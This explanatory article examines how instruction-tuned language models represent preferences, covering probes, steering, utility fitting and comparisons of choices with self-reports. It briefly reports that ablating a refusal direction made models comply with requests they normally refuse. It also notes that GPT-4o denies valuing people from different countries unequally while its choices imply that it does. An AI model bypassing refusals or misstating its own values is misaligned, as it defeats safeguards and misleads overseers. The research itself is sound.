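# How instruction-tuned language models represent their preferences and choices

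## What it means for a model to represent a preference

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Instruction-tuned models, the kind people talk to in chatbots, are versions that developers have trained further to answer requests. When given two tasks and told to complete one, such a model reliably picks some options over others, and in this functional sense it has preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-3-27B, a model that Google has released for anyone to run, on pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks. Requests for stories were among its favourites, and requests for help with bribery and false advertising ranked at the bottom. It is much less clear what happens inside the network when the model chooses. It might have an internal state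 that represents how good each option is and pick the better one, or it might make the same choices in some other way.

If researchers could detect an internal state that predicts a model's choices, they could estimate what the model favours without running thousands of comparisons, and might notice a shift in its preferences before the shift causes trouble. Safety researchers already train similar detectors for deception. Such a state would also matter to the debate over AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, because some theories of consciousness hold that a being needs internal evaluations to have experiences that feel good or bad. Those theories don't hold that evaluations are sufficient, so a state could pass every test for an evaluation without showing that the model experiences anything. Gilg and colleagues do not claim that their results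 show experience.

### One prompt through the network

A model might be given the prompt "Task A: write a poem about rain. Task B: solve 3x + 5 = 20. Choose one." It processes this text as a couple of dozen tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). A lookup table gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (5,376 in Gemma-3-27B).

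The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly shortened, the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

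$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}), \qquad x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

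Attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. In the example, the vectors over "write a poem about rain" therefore contain nothing about the equation or the coming choice, while the vectors over Task B can reflect both tasks. Only the last token of a prompt has access to all of it, so according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), that token is the natural place for any computation that depends on the whole input.

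After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the answer has to begin with "A" or "B". The odds between them depend only on the gap between their logits:

$$\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = e^{\,z_A - z_B}$$

A logit gap of 2 already means odds of about 7 to 1. The layers' processing of the poem and the equation can affect the answer's first token only by changing that gap.

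The input also needs a chat template, which marks who is speaking and where each turn ends. A model fresh from its initial training on a large body of text continues whatever text it is given, and might well respond to the example by adding a Task C. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable answers, and developers wrap each of these training examples in a fixed template. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the template for Gemma 3 and earlier models, which applies both in training and in use. A special token and the word "user" open the user's turn, and another special token closes it. A line break, the opening token again, the word "model" and a second line break follow, and the answer starts there. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces different tokens for the newer models, and other developers have their own, but the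 layouts are similar enough that Gilg and colleagues could match the templates of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, a model family from Alibaba, position by position at the end of the user's turn.

Turn-boundary tokens are the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. They are the same in every conversation and come after everything the user wrote, so if their vectors differ between two prompts, the difference must come from the prompts. This makes them a good place to look for how the model has interpreted a request. On Gemma, Gilg and colleagues took their main readings at the token that closes the user's turn.

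### Directions, and ways to read or change them

Researchers look at directions in the state vector because reading its 5,376 numbers one at a time reveals little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and the matrices that interact with it, without changing what the model does, so no single number in it has a privileged meaning. A direction is a vector $u$ of length one, and the projection $x \cdot u$ measures how far the state $x$ extends along it. In two dimensions, for example, if $x = (3, 1)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$.

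Researchers hope that some directions correspond to properties a person can name. Ferrando and colleagues trace this idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, to an older finding about word vectors, that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a result close to "Paris". Researchers have since found directions in language models for the sentiment of a text and for whether the model will refuse a request, but preferences may not work the same way.

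Probes are one of four techniques that recur in this research. A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a property from activations, the network's internal vectors. To train a linear probe, they collect the activation vector $x$ for each of many inputs and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is as close as possible to the property's value. The weights, scaled to length one, give a candidate for the direction that represents the property.

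Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Adding $2u$ to the toy state gives $(4.2, 2.6)$ and raises its projection from 2.6 to 4.6. In work that Ferrando and colleagues review, subtracting multiples of the sentiment direction made a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

Ablation removes the state's component along $u$, giving $x - (x \cdot u)\,u$, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The toy state becomes $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose projection on $u$ is zero. Ablating the refusal direction this way made models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

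Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations saved from another. In the primer's example, two prompts have different answers, and copying the output of one feed-forward block from the source run into the target run changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

A good probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats probing as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. Steering, ablation and patching give more direct evidence of use because they change the network and measure the effect on the output, but they can also mislead. An attempt to remove a property may leave enough behind for the model to recover it, or may damage other properties that correlate with it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews evidence of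 both problems. Later parts of a network also sometimes compensate for a change made earlier, so a direction may normally contribute to the output even if ablating it has no effect.

### Four things that look like a preference

Researchers use the word "preference" for several different things, and a probe can pick up any of them.

The preferences discussed here are the model's own, such as whether it would rather write a poem or solve an equation. The evidence for them is which tasks the model picks over repeated trials, against many alternatives.

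A model can also represent what somebody else prefers, and much of the work on "preference directions" is about this. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) starts from questions that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer, averages the residual stream over each kind of answer, and derives a direction from the difference. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains probes on a similar contrast, the chosen answer's final vector minus the rejected one's. In both cases the labels record which answer a human or machine rater liked better. A model could represent that information in great detail without it affecting which task the model picks. The ratings and the model's choices are probably related, because developers use such ratings in training and training shapes what a model picks. But researchers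 need separate evidence before they treat a direction derived from ratings as the model's own preference.

Some of a model's picks may reflect a bias towards whichever task comes first or carries the letter A, rather than a preference for the poem or the equation. Swapping the order exposes this. Suppose the model picks the poem in 90% of trials when the poem is Task A and in 10% when it is Task B. It picks slot A 90% of the time in both orders, and its average for the poem is 50%, which is no preference. If the figures were 90% and 70%, the average of 80% would suggest a real preference for the poem, plus a ten-point bias towards slot A. When Gilg and colleagues measured preferences, they assigned each pair to one of the two orders at random, which makes slot and task independent on average. In their steering experiments, they ran every pair in both orders.

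A choice the model has already made is the easiest thing to mistake for a preference. Just before the model outputs "B", the last token's vector must already favour "B" over "A", because the logits are computed from it. A probe that predicts the answer from that vector may therefore be accurate even if it has found only the pending answer. How much the model values an option should be readable when that option appears alone. Gilg and colleagues trained their main probe on activations from prompts that contained one task each, so the model had no choice to store and no answer slot to favour.

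### Evaluative and descriptive representations

It is harder to distinguish how good an option is to the model from what the option is like. Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as one that encodes how favourable an object is to the model in its current context, and contrast it with a representation of a descriptive property of the object. In their example, a system may represent an ice cream as good or as cold. To count as a preference, a state should also help cause the model's choice. If no later computation depended on the state, it would be at most a record of the preference.

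The trouble is that descriptive properties predict choices too. If a model nearly always picks mathematics over poetry, then a probe that has merely learned to detect mathematics will look like a probe for what the model prefers. Three tests help to tell the two apart:

1. The state predicts choices, including choices among tasks and topics that researchers held out when they fitted the probe.
2. The state changes when the preference changes, even though the task stays the same.
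3. Altering the state alters the choice.

Philosophers use similar criteria for representation in general. *Language Models as Models of Language*, drawing on Shea and Harding, says that a pattern of activation represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, if the system uses that information in its task, and if the pattern can sometimes be wrong. Predicting a model's choices from a pattern is evidence that the pattern carries information about them, and changing the choices by altering the pattern is evidence that the model uses that information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the general weakness of probing is that it can find information the model doesn't use, and that interventions partly address this. The requirement that the pattern can be wrong is more contested. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would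 drop it because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. The requirement also fits preferences badly, since there is no correct degree to which a model should like, for example, a poem about rain.

The test of changed preferences distinguishes a state that encodes "good" from one that encodes the task's content. Researchers tell the model that it finds poetry tedious, or have it play a character (a persona, in this literature) who does. Task A is still a poem about rain, so a state that encodes "poem" should stay roughly the same, while a state that encodes "good" should fall. But the prompt has changed too, and the state might just reflect the word "tedious" appearing near the word "poetry". To check for this, researchers can give the same conversation to a separate text encoder, a model that turns passages into vectors, and fit a probe to those vectors. If that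 probe's score shifts just as much, the wording alone may explain the change. Gilg and colleagues ran this comparison and report that one direction in Gemma-3-27B meets all three conditions.

Researchers can alter the state by adding to it, as in steering, or by taking it away, as in ablation and patching. Steering tests whether the state can change a choice, while ablation and patching test whether the model's ordinary choices depend on it. Adding to a direction might change the model's choices even though removing it would not, if the network also carries the same information along other directions.

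## Measuring preferences from choices and from self-reports

To test whether an internal state encodes a preference, researchers need an independent measurement of what the model prefers. They can record which options it chooses or ask it to rate them. Most work on these internal states uses choices, and the evidence on ratings suggests that choices are the safer measure.

### From picks to utilities

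Suppose a model picks the poem about rain over the equation in 84 of 100 trials. If the poem were always worth more to it by the same amount, it should pick the poem every time. The Thurstonian model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, explains the 16 exceptions by assuming that an option's value fluctuates from trial to trial. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, apply it to language models. In their version, option $A$ has a utility that follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$, independently of the other options, and the model picks whichever option has the higher utility in that trial. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so

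$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

If the two variances add up to 1 for every pair, this simplifies to $P(A \succ B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$. When the utilities are equal, the model has a 50% chance of picking either option. Its chance of picking A rises to 69% if A's utility is 0.5 higher, 84% if it is 1 higher, and 98% if it is 2 higher. The poem's utility is therefore one unit above the equation's. Separate variances allow for options that the model treats inconsistently. If both options had a variance of 2, the denominator would be 2, and a gap of 1 would give 69% instead of 84%.

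Because the formula uses only differences between utilities, adding 10 to every utility changes none of the probabilities. The fitted utilities give the order of the options and the distances between them, but they have no natural zero. A model that picks the poem over the equation might like both tasks, or might prefer to do neither.

To find the utilities, researchers use maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the numbers under which the observed picks would have been most probable. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of trials in which option $i$ beat option $j$, they maximise

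$$\sum_{i<j} \left[\, n_{ij} \log P(i \succ j) + n_{ji} \log P(j \succ i) \,\right].$$

With two options, the fitted utilities just reproduce the observed percentage. With three, an exact fit may be impossible. Suppose the poem beats the equation in 84 of 100 trials and the equation beats a tax form in 84 of 100. Each gap in utility should then be 1, so the poem should beat the tax form 98% of the time. If it wins only 80 of 100, no set of utilities can match all three results. The best fit in the simplified model sets both gaps to about 0.62, which predicts win rates of 73%, 73% and 89%. How well the best-fitting utilities predict the picks therefore measures how consistent the picks are with one another.

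An alternative is the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. It replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

An 84% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 290 points. After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the win was unexpected. With the common setting of at most 32 points per comparison, an option that beats an equally rated one gains 16, while one that was 290 points ahead gains about 5. Updating ratings this way takes little computation, but the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Fitting all the picks at once avoids this dependence. The two curves have nearly the same shape, so the choice between them probably matters less than the number of comparisons and how researchers select them.

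Testing every pair is rarely practical, since a set of 500 options has 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random set of pairs in which every option appears equally often, fit the utility model, and then look for untested pairs whose options have similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. They query some of those, refit, and repeat. A pair with an estimated utility gap of 3 would almost certainly produce the expected choice, so testing it would add little, whereas the result for a close pair can still change the ranking. For the same number of queries, this method gave more accurate utilities than random sampling.

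### Coherence grows with scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models' choices are consistent enough for utilities to describe them. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", and showed them in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they averaged over both orders of the options.

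They plotted most of their measures of coherence against the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that served as a proxy for scale. More capable models chose more decisively and more often kept the same choice when the options swapped places. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Flipping a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the probability was below 1%. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately on pairs left out of the fit.

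In larger models, the utility of a gamble such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which is how an expected-utility maximiser would value it. Larger models also valued intermediate states more in line with the outcomes those states were likely to lead to. This pattern broke down when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, for example by making hard work lower the chance of a promotion. This suggests that the models' valuations depended on plausible links between events, and not just on how pleasant each sentence sounded.

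To test whether the utilities predicted anything outside the two-option format, Mazeika and colleagues asked the models open questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is decent evidence that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B", though many of the free answers remain unexplained.

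It is less clear whose preferences these are. People broadly agree that a kayak is better than an asteroid impact, and a model could rank the two consistently because it learned that ranking from human text. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and they suggest overlapping training data as the cause. But no developer would have asked for some of the rankings. In those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. Coherence shows that utilities summarize the answers well, but the answers could still have quite different origins. *Utility Engineering* also reports that simple probes can predict the utilities from hidden states, which is the starting point for the work on preference directions.

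### Choosing between tasks

Gilg and colleagues used the same method, but their options were tasks, and the model chose which of the two to complete. This choice is closer to a revealed preference than a judgment about hypothetical events is. Mazeika and colleagues describe their own method as mainly one of stated preferences, because they ask the model directly which outcome it prefers.

The pool of 6,000 tasks came from five sources:

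- WildChat, a collection of real users' requests to chatbots
- Alpaca, a set of general instructions
- MATH, a set of competition problems
- BailBench, a set of harmful requests
- STRESS-TEST, a set of requests that bring different values into conflict.

The mixture gives the pool a wide spread, because ordinary instructions alone would include little that the model avoids. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to fit their probe, 1,000 to choose a setting of the fitting procedure, and 1,000 to test the result. They had a language model sort all the tasks into 14 topics, such as mathematics, coding and fiction. They evaluated the probe against utilities measured in a separate run on different tasks, so it could not score well by fitting noise specific to one run.

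The utilities seem stable enough to train a probe on. In an earlier round of the same project, Gilg fitted utilities for 10,000 tasks from the same five sources, with about 15 comparisons per task. Three repeat runs with different random seeds gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. If the remaining disagreement is random noise, even a perfect readout of the underlying utility would correlate at only about 0.97 (the square root of 0.94) with any single run, which still leaves plenty of room to tell good probes from bad ones. But the utilities didn't fit the individual choices perfectly, which capped the accuracy of any prediction based on them at about 87% of pairs.

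Refusals cause a more specific problem, because a model that declines both tasks has not chosen between them. When Gilg repeated the measurement on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the model refused in about 35% of cases involving harmful requests, 34% of those involving security and legal topics, and 26% of those involving attempts to manipulate a model. Probes did poorly on these topics and, surprisingly, did better when Gilg left the topics out of training than when he included them. He took this as a sign that refusals had distorted the utilities for these topics and that training on them added noise. If so, the measurements are least reliable on the tasks that matter most for safety. A low score for a bribery request might reflect both a real tendency to pick the other task and a refusal mechanism that has little to do with comparing the two.

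### Decision utility and experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, which is what a person's choices show they want, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad something feels as they live through it. The two can differ, as when someone chooses a stressful job and is miserable in it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which shares several authors with *Utility Engineering*, applies the idea of experienced utility to language models. It defines experienced utility as "the hedonic quality of an experience as it is lived" (quoted in *Do bots feel bad?*, 2026). The study takes no position on consciousness and claims to measure only functional pleasure and pain.

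The researchers had models choose between pairs of experiences, such as helping a user write a letter of acceptance to medical school and helping one fabricate an insurance claim, and fitted a utility to each experience. They also had the models rate themselves and measured the sentiment of their responses. The tests covered 56 models, according to *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, a summary in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

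The study also reports the missing zero point, which separates good experiences from bad ones, and models tried to end bad conversations when they could. Positive personal reflection scored +2.30, intellectual or creative work +1.32, and coding +0.70. Tedious tasks scored −0.33, help with deception or fraud −1.13, and attempts to jailbreak the model (to trick it out of its safety training) −1.63. These scores agree fairly well with what Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma-3-27B, where stories ranked near the top and bribery at the bottom. Conversations with a user in crisis scored −1.34. A model could consistently choose to help such a user and still rank the conversation among its worst, so one might want to keep the two kinds of utility separate.

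According to the abstract of *AI Wellbeing*, the measures agree more as models get larger. The choice of measure therefore matters more in smaller models, where a probe trained on self-reports might pick up something different from one trained on choices.

The researchers also tested whether changing one measure would change the others. They optimised texts and images, which they called euphorics, so that models would choose them over alternatives. One of the texts, optimised for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The optimisation used only forced choices, but the euphorics also raised self-reports and made responses more positive. The Center for AI Safety treats this as evidence that the measures reflect something shared. It is better evidence than a correlation, but a text full of pleasant things might make any kind of positive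 answer more likely, whether or not the model has a single state that all the measures track. This worry is less obvious for the optimised images, which look like noise to people, but models mentioned kittens, hearts and smiley faces when describing them.

### Asking the model for a number

Accurate self-reports would measure preferences with much less work than thousands of comparisons. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested the accuracy of self-reports by comparing models' ratings with internal probes. They studied eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, across 100 ten-turn conversations each. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They left the question and answer out of the rest of the conversation so that earlier ratings could not influence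 later ones.

For each of the four states, they built a probe by prompting a model to be, for example, sad or happy, and taking the difference between its average activations in the two conditions. They checked the probes in two ways. Steering along a probe shifted the tone of the model's answers in the expected direction, according to a separate judge model. In nearly all cases, responses written under an instruction to be happy, interested and so on also scored higher on the matching probe than those under the opposite instruction.

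Each probe was read twice, first over the model's response before the question and then at the token where its answer to the question begins. The probe scores from before the question were almost unrelated to the ratings. Even in the combinations of model and state where the association was positive and significant, they explained only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings on average. For scores read at the start of the answer, the average across combinations with a positive and significant association was 13.6%. Over a conversation, ratings of happiness, interest and focus tended to rise while the matching probe scores fell.

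Asking the model about its feelings changed the state being measured. The probe score shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as much, so the effect was not specific to questions about feelings.

The models seem to use the probe directions when they produce a rating. When Martorell and Bianchi steered along a probe, the matching rating rose or fell as expected in 25 of 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. But the ratings were not specific to the state in the question. A rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with each of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of itself also correlated with its rating of the user nearly as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant".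 Larger models did not do better on the main measures.

This result has several limitations. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may track the emotion a response expresses rather than some deeper state. They used a single wording for each state and tested compressed versions of models with at most 27 billion parameters. They also studied passing moods, not the value of tasks, and a model that reports its focus poorly could in principle still report accurately that it prefers fiction to spreadsheets.

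Studies that compare stated with revealed preferences more directly have had mixed results. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. Each model toured all four rooms before choosing where to go. When Claude Opus 4 could explore freely, it went first to the room on its stated interests in 9 of 10 sessions, and 42% of the letters it read were from that room, compared with the 25% expected if it had no preference.

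In other sessions, Tagliabue and Dung charged the models most for entering their favourite room, or paid them most for entering the one with criticism. They report reliable correlations between stated preferences and behaviour across the experiment, though these were stronger in some models and conditions. In a second experiment, they gave models a questionnaire on wellbeing and found that the answers were inconsistent under changes that should not matter, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word. Many other models refused to answer questions of this kind in 80 to 100% of cases, which Tagliabue and Dung attribute to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. A denial or affirmation that developers have trained into a model is weak evidence of its preferences.

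*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models how they felt about monetary gains and losses and had them make choices about money. The reported feelings were systematic, but unlike people in the same experiment, the models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. The study found no robust evidence that these ratings helped explain the models' choices once the sums involved were accounted for. It suggests that training towards agreeable, positive language might have inflated the ratings of gains. Mazeika and colleagues describe a starker mismatch, in which a model like GPT-4o may deny, when asked outright, that it values people from one country above people from another, while its choices between outcomes imply that it does.

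These results suggest that choices are a better target for probes than ratings. But choices are still not a neutral measurement, because a forced choice is also an answer to a question.

### Does the format create the preference?

A model that is allowed to answer only "A" or "B" will pick one even if it has no preference between the options. Researchers then fit utilities to answers that the model gave because the format required a choice. Perhaps the model had no preference between a poem and an equation until a prompt made it compare them, and a different prompt would have produced a different preference. Martorell and Bianchi cite earlier findings that models' survey answers depend on the order and labels of the options, and become more socially desirable when a model can infer that someone is assessing it.

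Mazeika and colleagues saw order effects even in the strongest models they tested. On pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often picked "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. They support this by showing that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into 50–50, makes the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting held-out choices. That result shows that these picks contain little information about the outcomes. But it would look the same if the models simply had a habit of picking one letter when nothing else decided the choice, so it doesn't establish that they use the letter to express anything.

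Randomising the order, as Gilg and colleagues did, stops a bias towards one slot from favouring any particular task, but it does not remove the bias's effect completely. Suppose a model would pick the poem 84% of the time on its merits, but in 30% of trials it picks slot A regardless. Under random order, the model picks the poem $0.7 \times 84\% + 0.3 \times 50\% \approx 74\%$ of the time, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.64. The ranking stays the same, but the spacing between close options becomes harder to measure.

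The correlation of 0.94 between repeat runs shows that the utilities are not mostly sampling noise. But the repeats used the same prompt format, so the utilities could still reflect an effect of the format, which would recur as reliably as a preference.

Changing the format is more informative. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typos, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming text. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. This is good evidence that superficial wording doesn't create the ranking, at least in those two models. But every version made the model choose between two options, so the results don't show what it would have done if it could have said it didn't care. The museum question and the four rooms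 move further from the forced choice, and in both the preferences carried over only partly.

Gilg and colleagues avoid some of the problem when they read the model's activations, because the prompt at that point contains a single task and asks for no comparison. This is an advantage, given the large shifts that Martorell and Bianchi found after a question. But the probe still learns to predict utilities derived from forced choices, so if that format systematically distorts the utilities, the probe can learn the distortion too.

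## How a preference direction is found

Once every task has a utility, researchers can find a preference direction by regression. They record the model's internal state for each task and look for the direction along which the states' positions best predict the utilities. Different methods give different directions from the same data, and a direction that predicts utilities well may encode something other than preference, such as the task's topic.

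### From activations to a tested direction

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg's first report on the project, describes the procedure most plainly. Gilg and colleagues later followed nearly the same steps. They gave Gemma-3-27B one task at a time as an ordinary user message and saved the residual stream at the end of the prompt. For the main probe, this produced a table with 4,000 rows, one for each training task, and 5,376 columns.

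Each combination of layer and token has its own table, so researchers have to choose one. Gilg and colleagues fitted probes at many layers and several tokens, compared them on held-out tasks, and chose layer 32 of 62 and the token that closes the user's turn. The final test should use different tasks from this comparison, because the best score among dozens of combinations is partly luck and would overstate the probe's accuracy.

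The next step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The fit penalises large weights, and a column that varies 100 times less than another needs a weight 100 times larger to affect the prediction equally. Without standardisation, the penalty would nearly exclude that column. After the fit, dividing each weight by its column's standard deviation converts the probe back to the model's units.

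Researchers then fit the probe with several penalty strengths and keep the one that predicts best on tasks outside the training set. Gilg and colleagues found correlations of 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 between predictions and utilities for penalties of 1,000, 4,642 and 21,544, so the choice among them made little difference.

The last step is to test the probe on separately measured utilities. The main score was the Pearson correlation, which stays the same if all the utilities are shifted or stretched. In the earlier report, the probe also predicted the model's pick in 77% of pairs. The utilities themselves cap this accuracy at about 87%.

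### Five ways to compute the direction

Ridge regression, which Gilg and colleagues used, works on the utilities directly. If task $i$ has standardised activations $x_i$ and utility $\mu_i$, it finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (\mu_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Without the penalty $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$, this would be ordinary least squares, which with 5,376 weights could fit all 4,000 utilities exactly, including their noise. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that least-squares probes put most of their weight on directions in which the activations barely vary, where small chance correlations with the target look like signal.

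The penalty shrinks the weights most in those directions. Suppose the activations have variance $\lambda$ along one of their principal components, the uncorrelated directions that together account for all their variation. With $n$ examples, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weight along that component by $n\lambda/(n\lambda + \alpha)$. For 4,000 tasks and a penalty of 4,642, it keeps 99% of the weight where the variance is 100, 46% where it is 1, and under 1% where it is 0.01. But a real preference signal would shrink just as much if it lay in a direction of low variance. *Pretty Linear Liars* therefore does not claim that a regularised probe will find the directions the network uses. A more common failure is that the probe learns a descriptive property that predicts the utilities instead of learning the preference itself.

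Logistic regression needs only yes-or-no labels. One can apply it to the choices themselves and skip the utilities:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (x_i - x_j)}} .$$

Here $w \cdot x$ is used as the utility. More often, researchers label single examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fits the weights to separate examples with and without a behaviour, again with standardised activations and a penalty. Splitting tasks into "liked" and "disliked" discards how much the model prefers one to another. The resulting direction can also depend on very few examples. When there are more dimensions than examples, some boundary nearly always separates the two classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the fit then converges on the boundary with the widest margin, and only the examples closest to that boundary determine its direction.

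The difference in means involves no fitting at all:

$$v = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-},$$

where $\bar{x}_{+}$ and $\bar{x}_{-}$ are the average activations over two contrasting sets, such as the model's favourite and least favourite tasks. A hundred examples of each can be enough. The danger is that everything that differs on average between the sets ends up in the direction. If the favourites are mostly long requests for stories and the others are one-line questions about fraud, $v$ will contain length, genre and legality along with any preference. Pairs help, because whatever the two members share cancels when one subtracts them.

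The first principal component doesn't use labels in the fit. It is the direction along which the activations vary most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \operatorname{Var}(u \cdot x).$$

This method can only find an evaluation if evaluation is the largest source of variation in the data. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) ensured this by choosing 175 value statements, such as one on whether abortion should be legal, that a Qwen model supported about as often as it opposed. The first component explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision, and they later named it the Valence-Assent Axis. With a less carefully chosen dataset, the method returns whatever else varies most. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) sometimes found that when they read activations at the last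 word of a statement, the top components captured that word and grouped together statements ending in "China", whether true or false. In a pool containing equations, stories and requests for help with bribery, the first component would probably reflect topic more than preference.

A newer method goes through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained nine of these on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The dictionaries for its middle layers held 16,384 directions, of which at most 64 were active at a time. Yap wrote pairs of prompts that should bring out or suppress a trait such as autonomy, and recorded how active each dictionary direction was on them. A ridge probe on those activities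 then predicted a label of 1 or 0. If the probe gives weight $w_j$ to dictionary direction $d_j$, the result in the residual stream is

$$v = \sum_j w_j d_j .$$

The autoencoder sets all but the strongest activities to zero, so slightly strengthening an inactive one would have no effect. Mapping the weights back avoids this problem.

When dictionary directions overlap, the mapping can produce a vector that moves the state towards a direction the probe gave a negative weight, meaning it was evidence against the trait. Suppose $d_1 = (1, 0)$ gets weight 1 and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ gets weight −0.5. Then $v = (0.7, -0.4)$ and $v \cdot d_2 = 0.1$, so adding $v$ moves the state slightly towards $d_2$. The probe also can't use anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and a direction found this way can predict well but fail to steer, as one of Yap's did. Yap did not compare these directions with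 a plain difference in means, so it isn't clear that the autoencoder improved them.

### Why the methods disagree

These methods can give different answers even on ideal data with no noise from sampling. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. Tasks the model likes have an average state of (0.5, 0), and tasks it dislikes have an average of (−0.5, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 0). Longer tasks also push both numbers up together, and long tasks are equally common among the liked and the disliked. With a little independent noise, the covariance matrix within each class might be

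$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If both classes follow a normal distribution with this covariance, the best linear classifier points along $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference in means:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 \\ -4.74 \end{pmatrix}.$$

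*The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) notes that logistic regression gives the same weights once it has enough data. The cosine between this direction and the difference in means is only 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees.

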